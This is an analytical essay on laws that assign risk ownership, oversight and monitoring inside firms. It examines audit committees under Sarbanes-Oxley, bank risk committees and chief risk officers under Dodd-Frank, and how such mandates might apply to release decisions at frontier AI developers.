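# Legal mandates that assign risk inside firms: finance, pharmaceuticals and frontier AI

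## What it means for a law to assign risk inside a firm

Most safety law limits what a company may sell or how much harm it may cause. A smaller body of law requires a company to make a particular committee, officer or unit responsible for a particular risk. Such a requirement is called a mandate. The US Congress wrote mandates for financial reporting into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and for large banks into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and federal rules on drug manufacturing contain an older one. More recently, the European Union and several American states have adopted rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of those rules also affect who inside the company is responsible for safety.

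Suppose a frontier AI company has finished training a model. Product staff want to release it. Safety staff say they have not finished testing it, for instance for how much it would help someone break into a computer network. Research staff say the tests measure the wrong thing, so finishing them would prove little. Who decides whether to release the model, and how could a law change that?

The two objections differ more than they seem to, and the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (final text of July 2025, reproduced in Zacherl 2025) has useful terms for the difference. A test has internal validity if its results are accurate within the test setting, which requires things like large enough samples and repeated runs. It has external validity if the results are a fair proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. The safety staff's complaint is about coverage and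 perhaps internal validity, and a few more weeks of testing would probably resolve it. The research staff doubt the tests' external validity, which more weeks of the same testing would not improve. Product staff can argue that there is no point waiting for uninformative tests, but the same premise supports the opposite conclusion, since a company with uninformative tests has no evidence that its model is safe. Because more data from the existing tests will not settle this argument, someone has to decide it.

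Without a legal mandate, the chief executive decides whether a product is safe enough to release, or lets someone else decide. A law cannot make the safety tests good, but it can require the head of safety to sign off before release, oblige a board committee to hear her objection, protect her from dismissal for objecting, or fine the company if nobody consulted her. These are very different measures, though people describe all of them as making someone "own" the risk.

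### Four meanings of owning a risk

Risk ownership, in the strict sense, is responsibility for managing a risk, and it usually belongs to whoever runs the activity that creates the risk. Risk oversight is supervision of that work by the board or one of its committees. In risk monitoring, executives who do not run the risky activity check and challenge those who do. Assurance is an independent check, by internal or external auditors, that the whole arrangement works as described.

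The Code uses almost the same four categories and gives examples of who might hold each. A risk committee or audit committee of the board could handle oversight. A chief risk officer or a vice president in charge of the company's safety framework could handle monitoring, and a head of internal audit could handle assurance. The examples of risk owners are the head of research and the head of product.

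So in the release dispute, the owners of the risk, in the strict sense, may well be the people with whom the safety staff are arguing. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a head of product who earns the credit for a launch while somebody else is responsible for its dangers has little reason to think about them. But the owner also has the strongest motive in the firm to find the risk acceptable. Oversight, monitoring and assurance exist largely to correct for that motive, and whether they do depends on what the people in those roles can make an owner do. "The head of safety owns safety" leaves unclear whether she is an owner, who can hold the model back, or a monitor, who can run assessments and write a damning report but cannot stop the release.

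### The three lines model

The usual template for dividing up these responsibilities comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body with more than 200,000 members. Its position paper, IIA (2020), sets out the current version, the Three Lines Model. The governing body, normally the board, is at the top. It answers to shareholders and other stakeholders, decides how much risk the organisation will accept, and delegates the running of the business to management. Management holds the first two lines. People in first-line roles deliver products and services and manage the risks that come with them. People in second-line roles provide expertise and support, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan, and can meet the auditor without managers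 present.

The first line therefore owns the risk, the second monitors it and the third provides assurance, while the board, which is not one of the three lines, is responsible for oversight. Jonas Schuett applied this scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In his description, the board delegates to management and oversees internal audit, while management and internal audit report to the board and coordinate with each other.

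Until 2020 the scheme was called the "three lines of defense", and it was more than twenty years old. IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a later explainer, reports critics' complaints that the word "lines" suggested rigid silos and a sequence in which a risk had to get past one line before the next looked at it. The revisers kept the numbers because they were familiar but redefined the lines as roles that operate at the same time. A team, or even one person, can now hold both first-line and second-line roles. That is sensible for a firm of thirty people, but less comforting in the release dispute, where it would allow the person who built the model to be the one responsible for challenging its release.

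The model does not give the second line the final decision. Some regulators, most notably in finance, require a chief risk officer to report directly to the board, and the IIA approves of this. Even then, the IIA maintains, first-line roles remain responsible for managing risk, and second-line roles are "never fully independent from management". The explainer describes risk staff who set limits and make policy as "in the kitchen making sausages", and therefore part of management. Internal auditors cannot make the final decision either, because they keep their independence by staying out of management's decisions.

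Under the three lines model, safety staff may object to the release and auditors may report that the company skipped its own procedure, but the decision stays with the heads of product and research, or with the chief executive above them, unless the board steps in. A law that simply requires "three lines" therefore does not give the head of safety a veto. Adding one may be a good idea, but it would depart from the model because it would make a monitor part-owner of the risk. American drug rules create something close to such a veto by giving a manufacturer's quality unit the authority to reject a finished product.

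The model also deserves somewhat less weight as evidence because it is a professional body's recommendation about good organisation, and the institute openly aims to make internal audit indispensable to governance. It does not show that firms with three lines suffer fewer disasters. Even Schuett, who argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should adopt the third line, concedes that poor implementation of the model is a common obstacle.

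### Describing a mandate

Six elements are enough to describe any mandate and to compare a banking statute with an AI law.

- A named holder: the committee, officer or unit that receives the responsibility. A duty on "the company" names nobody inside it.
- A decision right, meaning the power to approve, reject or stop something. The power to advise or report is a different and much weaker thing.
- Independence from the risky activity. The Code's drafters, for example, provide that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.
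- A reporting line. What matters is who hears the holder's objection, and whether someone who wants the release can intercept it on the way.
- Resources and access to information. The Code's list covers staff, money, information and computing power. The last is easy to overlook, but safety staff cannot run a large evaluation without it, and research and product staff want the same machines.
- A sanction. It makes a great difference who pays and for what. A fine for having no risk officer will produce a risk officer. A personal penalty for approving a bad release will produce a cautious one, possibly too cautious.

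Of the six, the decision right most directly affects who wins a dispute, but it is weak on its own. A head of safety can't use her veto if she learns about a launch only after it happens, and the veto does little if the chief executive can promptly replace her.

In practice, some of the elements also appear without the others, sometimes within one document. In the Code's fourth commitment, signatories agree to decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether they judge its risks acceptable. The release dispute concerns this kind of decision, but the commitment falls on the company and names no officer. The Code's monitoring provision describes an officer in some detail but gives that officer no power to stop anything. As for sanctions, the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that the Code is a voluntary framework that companies can use to demonstrate compliance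 with binding obligations in the EU's AI Act.

### Three tests of whether a mandate works

A firm's functions may disagree about which of them decides a question of risk. A legal mandate settles the dispute if the decision of the function it names stands even when others in the firm object.

One test is whether the law has moved formal authority. This can be checked by comparing the statute and the company's bylaws and committee charters with who held the power before. If a law requires a safety officer with the same powers that the company's head of safety already had, no formal authority has moved. This test is the easiest to run, and a company can pass it with documents alone.

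Whether actual decisions follow the assigned authority is harder to establish, because approval rates can mislead. A head of safety who has never blocked a release may be a rubber stamp, or she may be so formidable that product staff never bring her a model they expect her to refuse. Her approval rate is 100% either way. Better evidence is what happened after she refused a release that somebody powerful wanted, such as whether the launch date moved, whether anyone went over her head and succeeded, and whether she still had her job a year later. Firms seldom publish this information, and it tends to surface only after something has gone wrong.

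A law can settle who makes decisions inside a firm without reducing risk. Strictly speaking, the contest over authority ends once decisions follow the authority the law assigns, but legislators write mandates to reduce harm. Suppose the law gives safety staff the final say, and they hold every model until its tests are complete. If the research staff were right to doubt the tests, the company will delay some harmless models and release some dangerous ones while complying with the law. Changes in risk are also difficult to measure because disasters are rare, a law usually binds all the firms in its class at about the same time, and firms that voluntarily appoint strong risk officers may already have been careful.

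A law can pass the test of formal authority and fail the other two even when everyone complies with it. Product staff can describe a launch as a "limited preview" that falls outside the definition of a release. The chief executive can set a launch date and leave the safety staff to fit their tests to it. The head of safety can decide not to press an objection because she will need her colleagues' cooperation next month. The opposite also seems possible. A duty only to report to the board transfers no decision rights, but it might change decisions if it makes a chief executive unwilling to overrule an objection that the directors will read.

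### Control in law and control at work

*The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, gives a theoretical account of this gap. It examines how occupations such as medicine, law and accounting compete for control over kinds of work. As *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) explains, they compete in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. Legal control is a formal entitlement, such as a licence or a monopoly, while workplace control belongs to whoever does the work and solves the client's problem. Boundaries that look firm in professional rhetoric are full of grey areas in the workplace, where groups with no formal claim can take on the work.

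These contests usually start at work and reach the law last. In Nnona's example, psychologists began in the early twentieth century by administering tests in a field that psychiatrists dominated. They then argued for a larger role from the universities, and only later won legal recognition of a position they already held. A legislature can reverse this order by granting authority to staff who have not yet won it from their colleagues. If Abbott's sequence is a fair guide, those staff should expect trouble. AI safety staff are perhaps somewhere in between. They already run tests, which gives them a foothold, but the researchers who built the model can dispute what the results mean.

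Contests can also end short of outright victory. One group may subordinate another, as physicians did with nurses, or the two may share the territory. In the release dispute, safety staff might win the legal right to approve a model while research staff decide which tests count as valid.

The analogy is limited because Abbott wrote about whole occupations, while the functions of an AI company are departments. People in different departments may have the same training and move between teams, and a chief executive can redraw departmental boundaries far more quickly than anyone could change the boundary between medicine and nursing.

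There is evidence from inside an organised workplace, though, from people rather like the research staff. Evans's *Resisting or Governing Risk?* draws on a 17-month ethnographic study of a scientific community subject to legal safety rules. The scientists could appeal to both professional norms and legal requirements, and in small everyday contests the powerful ones claimed authority over rules that would otherwise have threatened their autonomy. This is one community, and scientists who take charge of safety rules may apply them well, perhaps better than an outsider would. But the contests still determined who had authority over the rules, even though the rules were in force throughout.

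## Audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Companies whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Before 2002, the managers who prepared the accounts generally also picked the auditor, negotiated its fee and could replace it. An auditor that thought a company was booking revenue too early had to raise this with the managers who would decide whether to rehire it.

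The usual remedy was an audit committee, a committee of the board that oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had long encouraged such committees. Its interest dates to the early 1940s, according to its *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), and the stock exchanges first required the committees in the 1970s, largely at its urging. Large listed companies needed a committee with a majority of independent members, but the rules did not define "independent", and directors with ties to the company often served, according to Kim and Klein (2017), *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes*. In December 1999 the exchanges began to require at least three members, all of them independent, and gave companies 18 months to comply. In 2002 only 67.3 percent of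 the firms in Kim and Klein's sample complied.

By July 2002, the energy company Enron had collapsed and the telecoms company WorldCom had admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both. Enron had an audit committee, so having one was evidently not enough. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law that month and took control of the auditor away from management.

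### What section 301 transferred

Section 301 of the Act required the SEC to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short of certain standards. The SEC did so in Rule 10A-3, which took effect in April 2003. Most listed companies had to comply by October 2004 at the latest.

Audit committee members must be independent of the company. Under the federal rule, they may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from it beyond their pay as directors, and they may not be "affiliated" with it, which roughly means controlling it or being under its control. The SEC also counts fees to a member's spouse, or to a law firm, consultancy or investment bank where the member is a partner, as fees to the member. It refused to allow exceptions for special circumstances, which the 1999 rules had permitted and companies including Apple and Costco had used. If a company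 has no audit committee, the whole board counts as the committee and every director must qualify. The federal definition doesn't cover some business relationships, such as lending to the company, which the SEC left to the exchanges.

The most important provision makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor. The committee has ultimate authority over the audit fee and the terms of the engagement, and it can dismiss the auditor. The auditor reports directly to the committee. The SEC reasoned that if an auditor regards management as its employer, it may have too little incentive to raise concerns.

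The committee's responsibility includes "resolution of disagreements between management and the auditor regarding financial reporting". The SEC was explicit that the rule divides responsibility only between the committee and management, so shareholders can still vote on the choice of auditor if local law or the company's own rules let them. The word "resolution" is a little vague. The committee can presumably tell management to accept the auditor's position, but it cannot tell the auditor to accept management's, because the auditor still decides which opinion to sign.

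The rest of the rule is meant to help the committee use this authority. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, who may not volunteer bad news. The committee must therefore set up a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, and employees must be able to submit theirs confidentially and anonymously. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them and for the auditor. Some commenters wanted a standard complaints procedure, but the SEC left the design to each committee. The SEC also asked whether to put internal auditors under the committee, but dropped the idea when most respondents opposed it. On internal audit, the federal rule is narrower than the Three Lines Model, in which the board hires and fires the chief internal auditor.

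A company that breaks the audit committee rule can lose its listing. This penalty hurts shareholders too, and is perhaps too heavy to use often. It also works better against defects in a committee's structure than against defects in its behaviour. An exchange can check whether a director takes consulting fees, but it cannot easily discover that the chief financial officer picked the auditor and the committee merely approved the choice. Delisting is also slow. Kim and Klein explain that a NASDAQ company in breach receives a letter, can ask for a hearing, and usually gets a timetable for fixing the problem. They expect companies to have less freedom to ignore the requirements since 2002, because violators now also risk SEC enforcement and shareholder lawsuits.

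### What stayed with management

Managers still own the risk, in the strict sense, under the Act. They prepare the accounts, choose among permitted accounting treatments, and build the internal controls meant to catch errors. The Act strengthened their responsibility for the accounts by requiring the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify the company's annual and quarterly reports.

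The Act gave audit committees control over one form of assurance, the external audit. The equivalent in the dispute over releasing an AI model would be a law that let a board committee hire, pay and dismiss the outside experts who test the model, while research and product staff continued to build and launch it. The committee would have real authority, since it could replace an evaluator who was too friendly with the research staff. But it could not veto the launch, and the effect of an objection from the experts would depend on how much it harmed the company. An auditor's objection does serious harm because a listed company badly needs a clean opinion on its accounts.

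Stock exchange rules then extended the audit committee's responsibilities to include risk. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management, but leaves assessing and managing risk to the chief executive and senior managers. The rule does not give the committee power to decide these policies, and directors recruited for their knowledge of accounts may have to discuss subjects such as computer security. Congress later required large banks to have a separate risk committee.

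### Who negotiates the audit fee

The audit fee is a good test of whether practice follows the rule, because the committee has ultimate authority over it and companies publish the amount. But fees normally change little from year to year, and a stable fee does not show who set it. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, therefore studied the recession of 2008–09, which gave audit committees and CFOs opposite reasons to want a change.

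Chief financial officers had reason to push audit fees down, because a lower fee directly raises net income and less audit work may also give managers more room to make earnings look better. Audit committees had reason to resist. In a recession, companies are more likely to fail and to manipulate their earnings, and they may cut back on internal controls, so a careful audit takes more work and costs more.

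Beck and Mauldin measured power mainly by length of service, comparing the average time that audit committee members had served on the board with the chief financial officer's time at the company. Because five years of board meetings are hardly equivalent to five years in a full-time job, they ranked committees against other committees and finance chiefs against other finance chiefs, then sorted each group into quartiles. A company could therefore have a committee in the lowest quartile and a finance chief in the highest. The sample contained 9,214 firm-years (each being one company in one year), according to Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees*.

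Across the whole sample, fees in 2008–09 were 4 percent lower than in 2006–07. The recession cut disappeared where the committee ranked two quartiles above the finance chief, and doubled where the finance chief ranked two quartiles above the committee. If the average is a fair baseline, the doubled cut was about 8 percent. Other measures of power gave similar results, and the pattern was the same whether the company was a major or minor client of its auditor. The chief executive's length of service did not affect the balance.

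Beck and Mauldin also found that the audit committee and the finance chief each influence the fee mainly when the other is less powerful. Under the rule, the finance chief's seniority should be irrelevant, so this finding suggests that the law did not settle the matter. Committees still have some influence, since an experienced committee facing a newer finance chief held the fee up. Accounting Today's headline therefore overstates the result. Mauldin advised investors to look up the two tenures in the company's filings and see which is longer.

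Length of service is a rough proxy for power, and a finance chief who has been around for fifteen years may simply know which parts of an audit are wasteful. A lower fee does not necessarily mean a worse audit either, though Mauldin points to other research in which downward pressure on fees went together with more misstatements. The study also has no observations from before the Act, so it can show that outcomes varied among companies under the same rule, but not how much the rule changed them. Finance chiefs may have dominated nearly all of these negotiations in 2001 and only some of them in 2008, in which case section 301 would have had a considerable effect.

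An audit committee can approve a fee that the finance chief has already negotiated without breaking the law, because it has still exercised its ultimate authority, at least on paper. Mauldin doubted that further legislation would help, arguing that the mandate was already clear and that old habits of influence were hard to change.

### What auditors said about their clients

The best evidence on change over time comes from auditors. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, which followed up similar research they had done in 1999–2000. The interviews took place in 2006, according to *CFO* magazine, which covered an earlier version of the paper.

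The auditors said audit committees had improved greatly since the Act. Before it, they had often found committees passive and ritualistic, but they now described them as active, better informed and more powerful, with members who asked aggressive questions. Auditors met with committees two or three times a year in 2000 and more than six times a year on average by 2006. The auditors also believed that certification by the two top executives had made financial reporting more honest.

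Their reports were much less encouraging about the powers that section 301 transfers. Many still saw management as the main influence on hiring and dismissing auditors, and some thought that chief executives had become more involved since the Act. One auditor said of the committee's legal responsibility, "We acknowledge that readily in our engagement letters." Wright told CFO that managers work with the auditors every day, so a committee naturally defers to their judgment about whether to keep the firm. It is hard to see how a rule could prevent this, or whether it should, since managers know things about the auditor's work that the committee doesn't.

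These admissions are also fairly credible. Accounting firms depend on being seen as independent, so their partners gain nothing by telling researchers that the managers they audit still choose the auditor.

About half of the auditors said that talking to the audit committee did not help to resolve disagreements with management over the accounts, and auditors and managers often tried to reach a settlement before the committee heard about the problem. Management may give way early because both sides expect the committee to back the auditor, in which case the mandate is working even though the committee never rules on anything. Alternatively, managers may dislike bringing problems before the committee, and the auditor, wanting to stay on good terms with them, may agree to something the committee would have rejected. Wright allowed for both possibilities. Interviews can't really separate them,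 because that would require knowing the terms of the private settlements.

### Who chooses the committee

A chief executive who can't overrule the audit committee may still be able to influence who sits on it. Rules made after the Act keep chief executives off the nominating committee, the board committee that proposes new directors. They also require a company to disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. Interview studies suggest that keeping chief executives off the nominating committee doesn't fully prevent their influence. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one such study, 73 percent of directors said that chief executives influence the selection of audit committee members.

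Bedford and colleagues looked for the same influence in data on 21,039 firm-years from 2006 to 2017. They scored each chief executive's power by giving one point for each of 12 characteristics, such as chairing the board, having founded the company, or having more social ties than usual to the nominating committee. They also counted the accounting experts on the audit committee, meaning directors who had prepared or audited a public company's accounts. Companies with more powerful chief executives appointed fewer accounting experts. An increase in the power score from 3 to 6, the 25th to the 75th percentile, was associated with a 23 percent lower probability of appointing one.

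That figure is a fall of about three percentage points from a base of 13 percent, which includes all the years in which a company appointed nobody to the committee. The estimate comes from the 5,990 firm-years with at least one new member, and the company appointed an expert in 2,776 of those, or 46 percent. A fall of three points from that base is a drop of about 7 percent. In 85 percent of all firm-years, the committee also already had at least one accounting expert, so powerful chief executives do not seem to be keeping accountants off audit committees on a large scale.

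The difference in the kind of expert is more striking. On committees that had experts, an average of 81 percent of the experts had no social ties to the chief executive at companies with less powerful chief executives, compared with 65 percent at companies with more powerful ones. Part of this gap may come from how power was measured, because ties to the nominating committee count toward the power score, and a chief executive who knows many directors will probably know more of the accountants among them. Experts were also somewhat less likely to chair the committee under a powerful chief executive.

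Bedford and colleagues found no support in several tests for the idea that good experts avoid domineering bosses. Experts were no more willing to join such bosses' companies when the risk of lawsuits was lower or the company was especially admired. They did not leave more often, and their pay was lower, whereas reluctant experts would be expected to demand a premium. These results make selection by the chief executive a more plausible explanation, though the evidence is all correlational.

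The last step of Bedford and colleagues' paper is the weakest. They argue that powerful chief executives use accounting discretion to meet or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts when the experts on the audit committee are less effective. The estimated effect was 0.055 with weak experts, which is significant only at the 10 percent level, and 0.049 with strong ones, which is not significant. Because the two estimates are nearly the same and the second comes from a smaller sample, they are poor evidence that strong experts restrain chief executives.

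### Evidence that the mandate worked

The most direct evidence in the Act's favour is an experiment on the kind of dispute that section 301 assigns to the committee. *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments* (2008) compares how 372 audit committee members of public companies, 131 questioned before the Act and 241 after it, judged a case in which the auditor wanted to adjust the accounts. Members questioned after the Act supported the auditor significantly more and felt more responsible for resolving the issue. The increase in support came from members who were certified public accountants. The committee's membership therefore matters a good deal, which makes Bedford and colleagues' findings about social ties more worrying than their findings about numbers.

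For *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors, who said that the Act had improved audit committees' monitoring and credited financial expertise and the internal control requirements. They disagreed about the committee's role in accounting disputes because they read the law differently. Financial executives surveyed for the Journal of Accountancy also reported that committees had become more independent and active, and that members asked them more questions. The executives had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since they were the ones being questioned.

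It is harder to say that section 301 caused all this. The same Act introduced certification and a new regulator for accounting firms, and the SEC tightened its rules on auditor independence at about the same time. Auditors and directors had also just watched Arthur Andersen collapse. A committee member might well have sided with the auditor in 2004 even without the new rule on who hires the auditor.

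The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible. Comparisons over time show that committees do far more than they used to, and 30 auditors who were willing to criticise management agreed. Comparisons between companies after the Act show that management still often gets its way on appointments and fees. Most likely, section 301 gave committees a power they had mostly lacked, and those with experienced members and accounting knowledge use it, while others let management go on much as before.

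The evidence that the accounts became more reliable is weaker. Bedford and colleagues cite several studies that link accounting experts on the committee with better financial reporting, but well-run companies may be more inclined to appoint experts. Kim and Klein avoided this problem by studying the 1999 exchange rule, which forced noncompliant companies to change their committees. They followed the share prices of 1,122 firms around the dates when the rule took shape. The companies that had to change did not gain on average, which suggests that investors did not expect independent committees to be valuable. Kim and Klein also found no improvement in reporting quality at these companies relative to those that already complied.

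This is a serious negative result for independence requirements, but it is weaker evidence about section 301. The study tests the 1999 rule, which changed who sat on the committee, and not the powers over the auditor that Congress added in 2002. Only about 1.2 percent of the firms had recently restated their earnings when the process began, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in restatements. The period after the change also overlapped with the Enron scandal, so Kim and Klein put more weight on the share prices.

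Companies can also satisfy an independence rule without changing much. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that some boards reclassified directors, and presents this as partial support for the view that such reforms are window dressing. For audit committees, Kim and Klein found some evidence that firms did not comply mainly in this way.

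Adding independent directors may also hurt some companies. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used the same wave of regulation to study companies that had to add outside directors to their boards. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard. The Act partly protects audit committees from this problem by having the auditor report directly to them and giving them money for their own advisers. Without this help, an equally independent committee would depend on the managers it oversees for information.

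## Risk committees and chief risk officers under the Dodd-Frank Act

A bank whose audit committee ensures that its accounts are accurate can still take risks that will ruin it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, leading members of Congress concluded that bank directors had overseen those risks poorly. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 provided for a separate board risk committee to oversee a bank's risk-management policies and framework. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank and the supervisor of large banks' parent companies, then added a requirement for a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads risk management.

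### What Congress required and what the Fed added

Section 165(h) of the Act requires the Fed to write rules that make large banks set up a risk committee to oversee risk management across the company. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex firm, and the Fed decides how many members must be independent. Wishnick's 2026 law review article *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* explains that section 165 also lets the Fed add other standards it considers appropriate for keeping banks sound and the financial system stable.

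The Federal Reserve completed its rules in March 2014 as part of Regulation YY. Section 252.33, *Risk-management and risk committee requirements*, covers the largest banks. Their risk committees approve and periodically review the bank's risk-management policies and oversee the framework for carrying them out. This must be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", so a bank can't give the job to its audit committee. The committee must have a written charter approved by the board, report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly and keep full records of its proceedings. It needs only an independent chair, unlike an audit committee, whose members must all be independent. The chair must be a director who has not worked for the bank in the past three years and has no close relative who was recently one of its executives.

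The CRO requirement comes from the Fed, although people often attribute it to the Act. The Act does not explicitly mention such an officer (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). The idea was already in international principles for bank governance when the Fed proposed it in December 2011 as one of the standards that section 165 allowed it to add.

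Under section 252.33, the CRO oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole bank and monitors whether the bank stays within them. The CRO also oversees the testing of risk controls, reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee, and is responsible for "resolving risk-management deficiencies in a timely manner". The bank must pay the CRO in a way consistent with an objective assessment of its risks. The CRO reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive.

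### Which banks the rules cover

The Act originally required a risk committee at every publicly traded bank with at least $10 billion in assets. The Fed required a chief risk officer at banks with at least $50 billion. These larger banks had until January 2015 to comply, and the smaller ones had until July 2015.

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for risk committees to $50 billion in assets, and the Fed revised its rules to match in 2019. Section 252.33 now applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and a bank that reaches that threshold remains subject to the section until its assets have been below $100 billion for four consecutive quarters. A companion provision covers banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion, whose committees must also receive reports from a chief risk officer.

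The thresholds may change again. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, June 2026) reported that the Fed would soon revise the size thresholds in the rules it adjusts to a bank's size, according to Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) listed American Express and the American arm of Deutsche Bank among the biggest beneficiaries. American Express had $271 billion in assets in 2024, so the Fed would have to nearly triple the $100 billion threshold to release it from section 252.33. Its gains would presumably come from changes to capital and similar rules.

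EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that the Fed was considering indexing the fixed-dollar thresholds in its regulations every five years. This could affect risk committees because Regulation YY has such thresholds, and indexing them might gradually exempt banks near the bottom of the range. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* also proposed amendments to Regulation YY in November 2025, but these concerned stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) made its stress-test changes final on September 30.

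### A direct line to the board, but no veto

Regulation YY helps a CRO most in an internal dispute by requiring the CRO to report to the board's risk committee. Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to keep a profitable position that exceeds a risk limit, and the chief executive sides with the traders over the CRO's objection. Because of the reporting duty, the chief executive cannot lawfully keep that objection from the directors.

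Section 252.33 does not give the CRO power to stop a trade. It gives the risk committee authority over policies, not individual trades. The committee could approve a policy that lets the CRO enforce hard limits, but that veto would come from the bank rather than the rule. The CRO's duty to resolve deficiencies is also awkward, since resolving one may mean changing what the trading desk does, and the rule does not require the desk to obey.

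The rule also does not specify who hires and dismisses the CRO. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee hires, pays and can fire the outside auditor. Section 252.33 requires only that the bank appoint a CRO, so the chief executive could choose and later replace that person. The rule's clause on pay offers some protection, but it may not reassure a CRO who fears dismissal.

An equivalent rule at the frontier AI company in the release dispute would require the head of safety to oversee limits on dangerous capabilities and report any breach to both the chief executive and a board committee. Product staff could not suppress the report, but they could still launch the model unless the chief executive or the board stopped them.

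### Banks that had to comply

Many banks already had a risk committee or a CRO in 2010, while others had to add one, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues could compare the two groups. They used hand-collected data on 94 publicly traded banks from 2005 to 2015, or 980 bank-years. They measured risk mainly by the volatility of a bank's daily share returns, but also by tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year.

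The study mainly compares the change in risk at banks that the law forced to comply with the change at large banks that already complied. Both groups were subject to the rest of the Act, including new stress tests and trading restrictions, so the comparison should cancel out those effects if they were similar in both groups. Of the 52 banks with more than $10 billion in assets both when the Act passed and as the deadline approached, 14 had no risk committee in 2010 and 38 did. Risk fell a good deal in both groups. It fell somewhat more at the banks that already had a committee, but the difference was not statistically significant.

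A separate test compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, on either side of the $10 billion threshold. These banks were broadly similar in size, but only those above the threshold had to have a risk committee. If committees reduced risk, risk should have dropped at the threshold, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant drop.

There is much less evidence on CROs. Only 23 banks were above $50 billion at both dates, and 19 of them already had a CRO, which left four that had to appoint one. In one test, risk at these four rose relative to the other 19 by about 23 percent of the typical bank's risk. The increase disappeared when the test excluded 2008 and 2009. One simple explanation is that risk had risen more during the crisis at banks with a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards, which made the other four look worse by comparison. There were too few banks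 near $50 billion to run the threshold test for CROs.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), the later published version, reaches the same conclusion about causation. The researchers summarise the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 variants of the analysis, with five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the variants, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the other 83 percent. Chance alone would produce about as many favourable results but fewer unfavourable ones. However, the variants reuse many of the same banks, so I would not count the unfavourable results as 17 separate findings that the mandate backfired.

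This finding doesn't prove that risk committees are useless. The study excluded banks that failed or were acquired, so it would mostly miss the benefit of a committee that saved its bank from failure. The researchers also couldn't tell from public filings whether a CRO in practice reported to both the committee and the chief executive, or whether the committee's members understood risk. They counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive had the word "risk" in their title, so the results show whether the post existed but little about how much power it carried.

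When the Dodd-Frank Act passed, most large banks already had the risk committee and chief risk officer it required, so at those banks the law mainly made an existing arrangement compulsory.

Lower risk may also be the wrong measure of a committee's success. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by the finance professor René Stulz and colleagues, argues that a bank with better information about its risks might sensibly take more of them. It too found no reduction in risk at banks that the Act required to set up a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did better, especially when the members had expertise in risk, though their share prices were more volatile. But boards that chose to create a committee probably differ in other ways from those that were required to.

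### Why strength can matter when presence does not

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion by examining the strength of banks' risk functions, which they measured with an index of six characteristics of each bank's CRO and board committee. Banks with a high score in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008 and a smaller share of bad loans.

As Balasubramanyan and colleagues explain, Ellul and Yerramilli defined a CRO so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008. A chief credit officer or chief compliance officer with bank-wide responsibilities counted. Their results therefore reflect differences in how strong the risk function was, not in whether banks had a CRO in the crisis years. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not observe that strength. Strong risk functions could well reduce risk while a law requiring some risk function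 has no effect, if banks that comply reluctantly create weak ones.

The index's weakness is that banks choose how strong to make their risk functions, and careful banks may choose strong ones. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this statistically, partly by using changes at similar banks to predict changes in a bank's own index. The forced-compliance comparison tests something less interesting, but it is a cleaner test of cause and effect.

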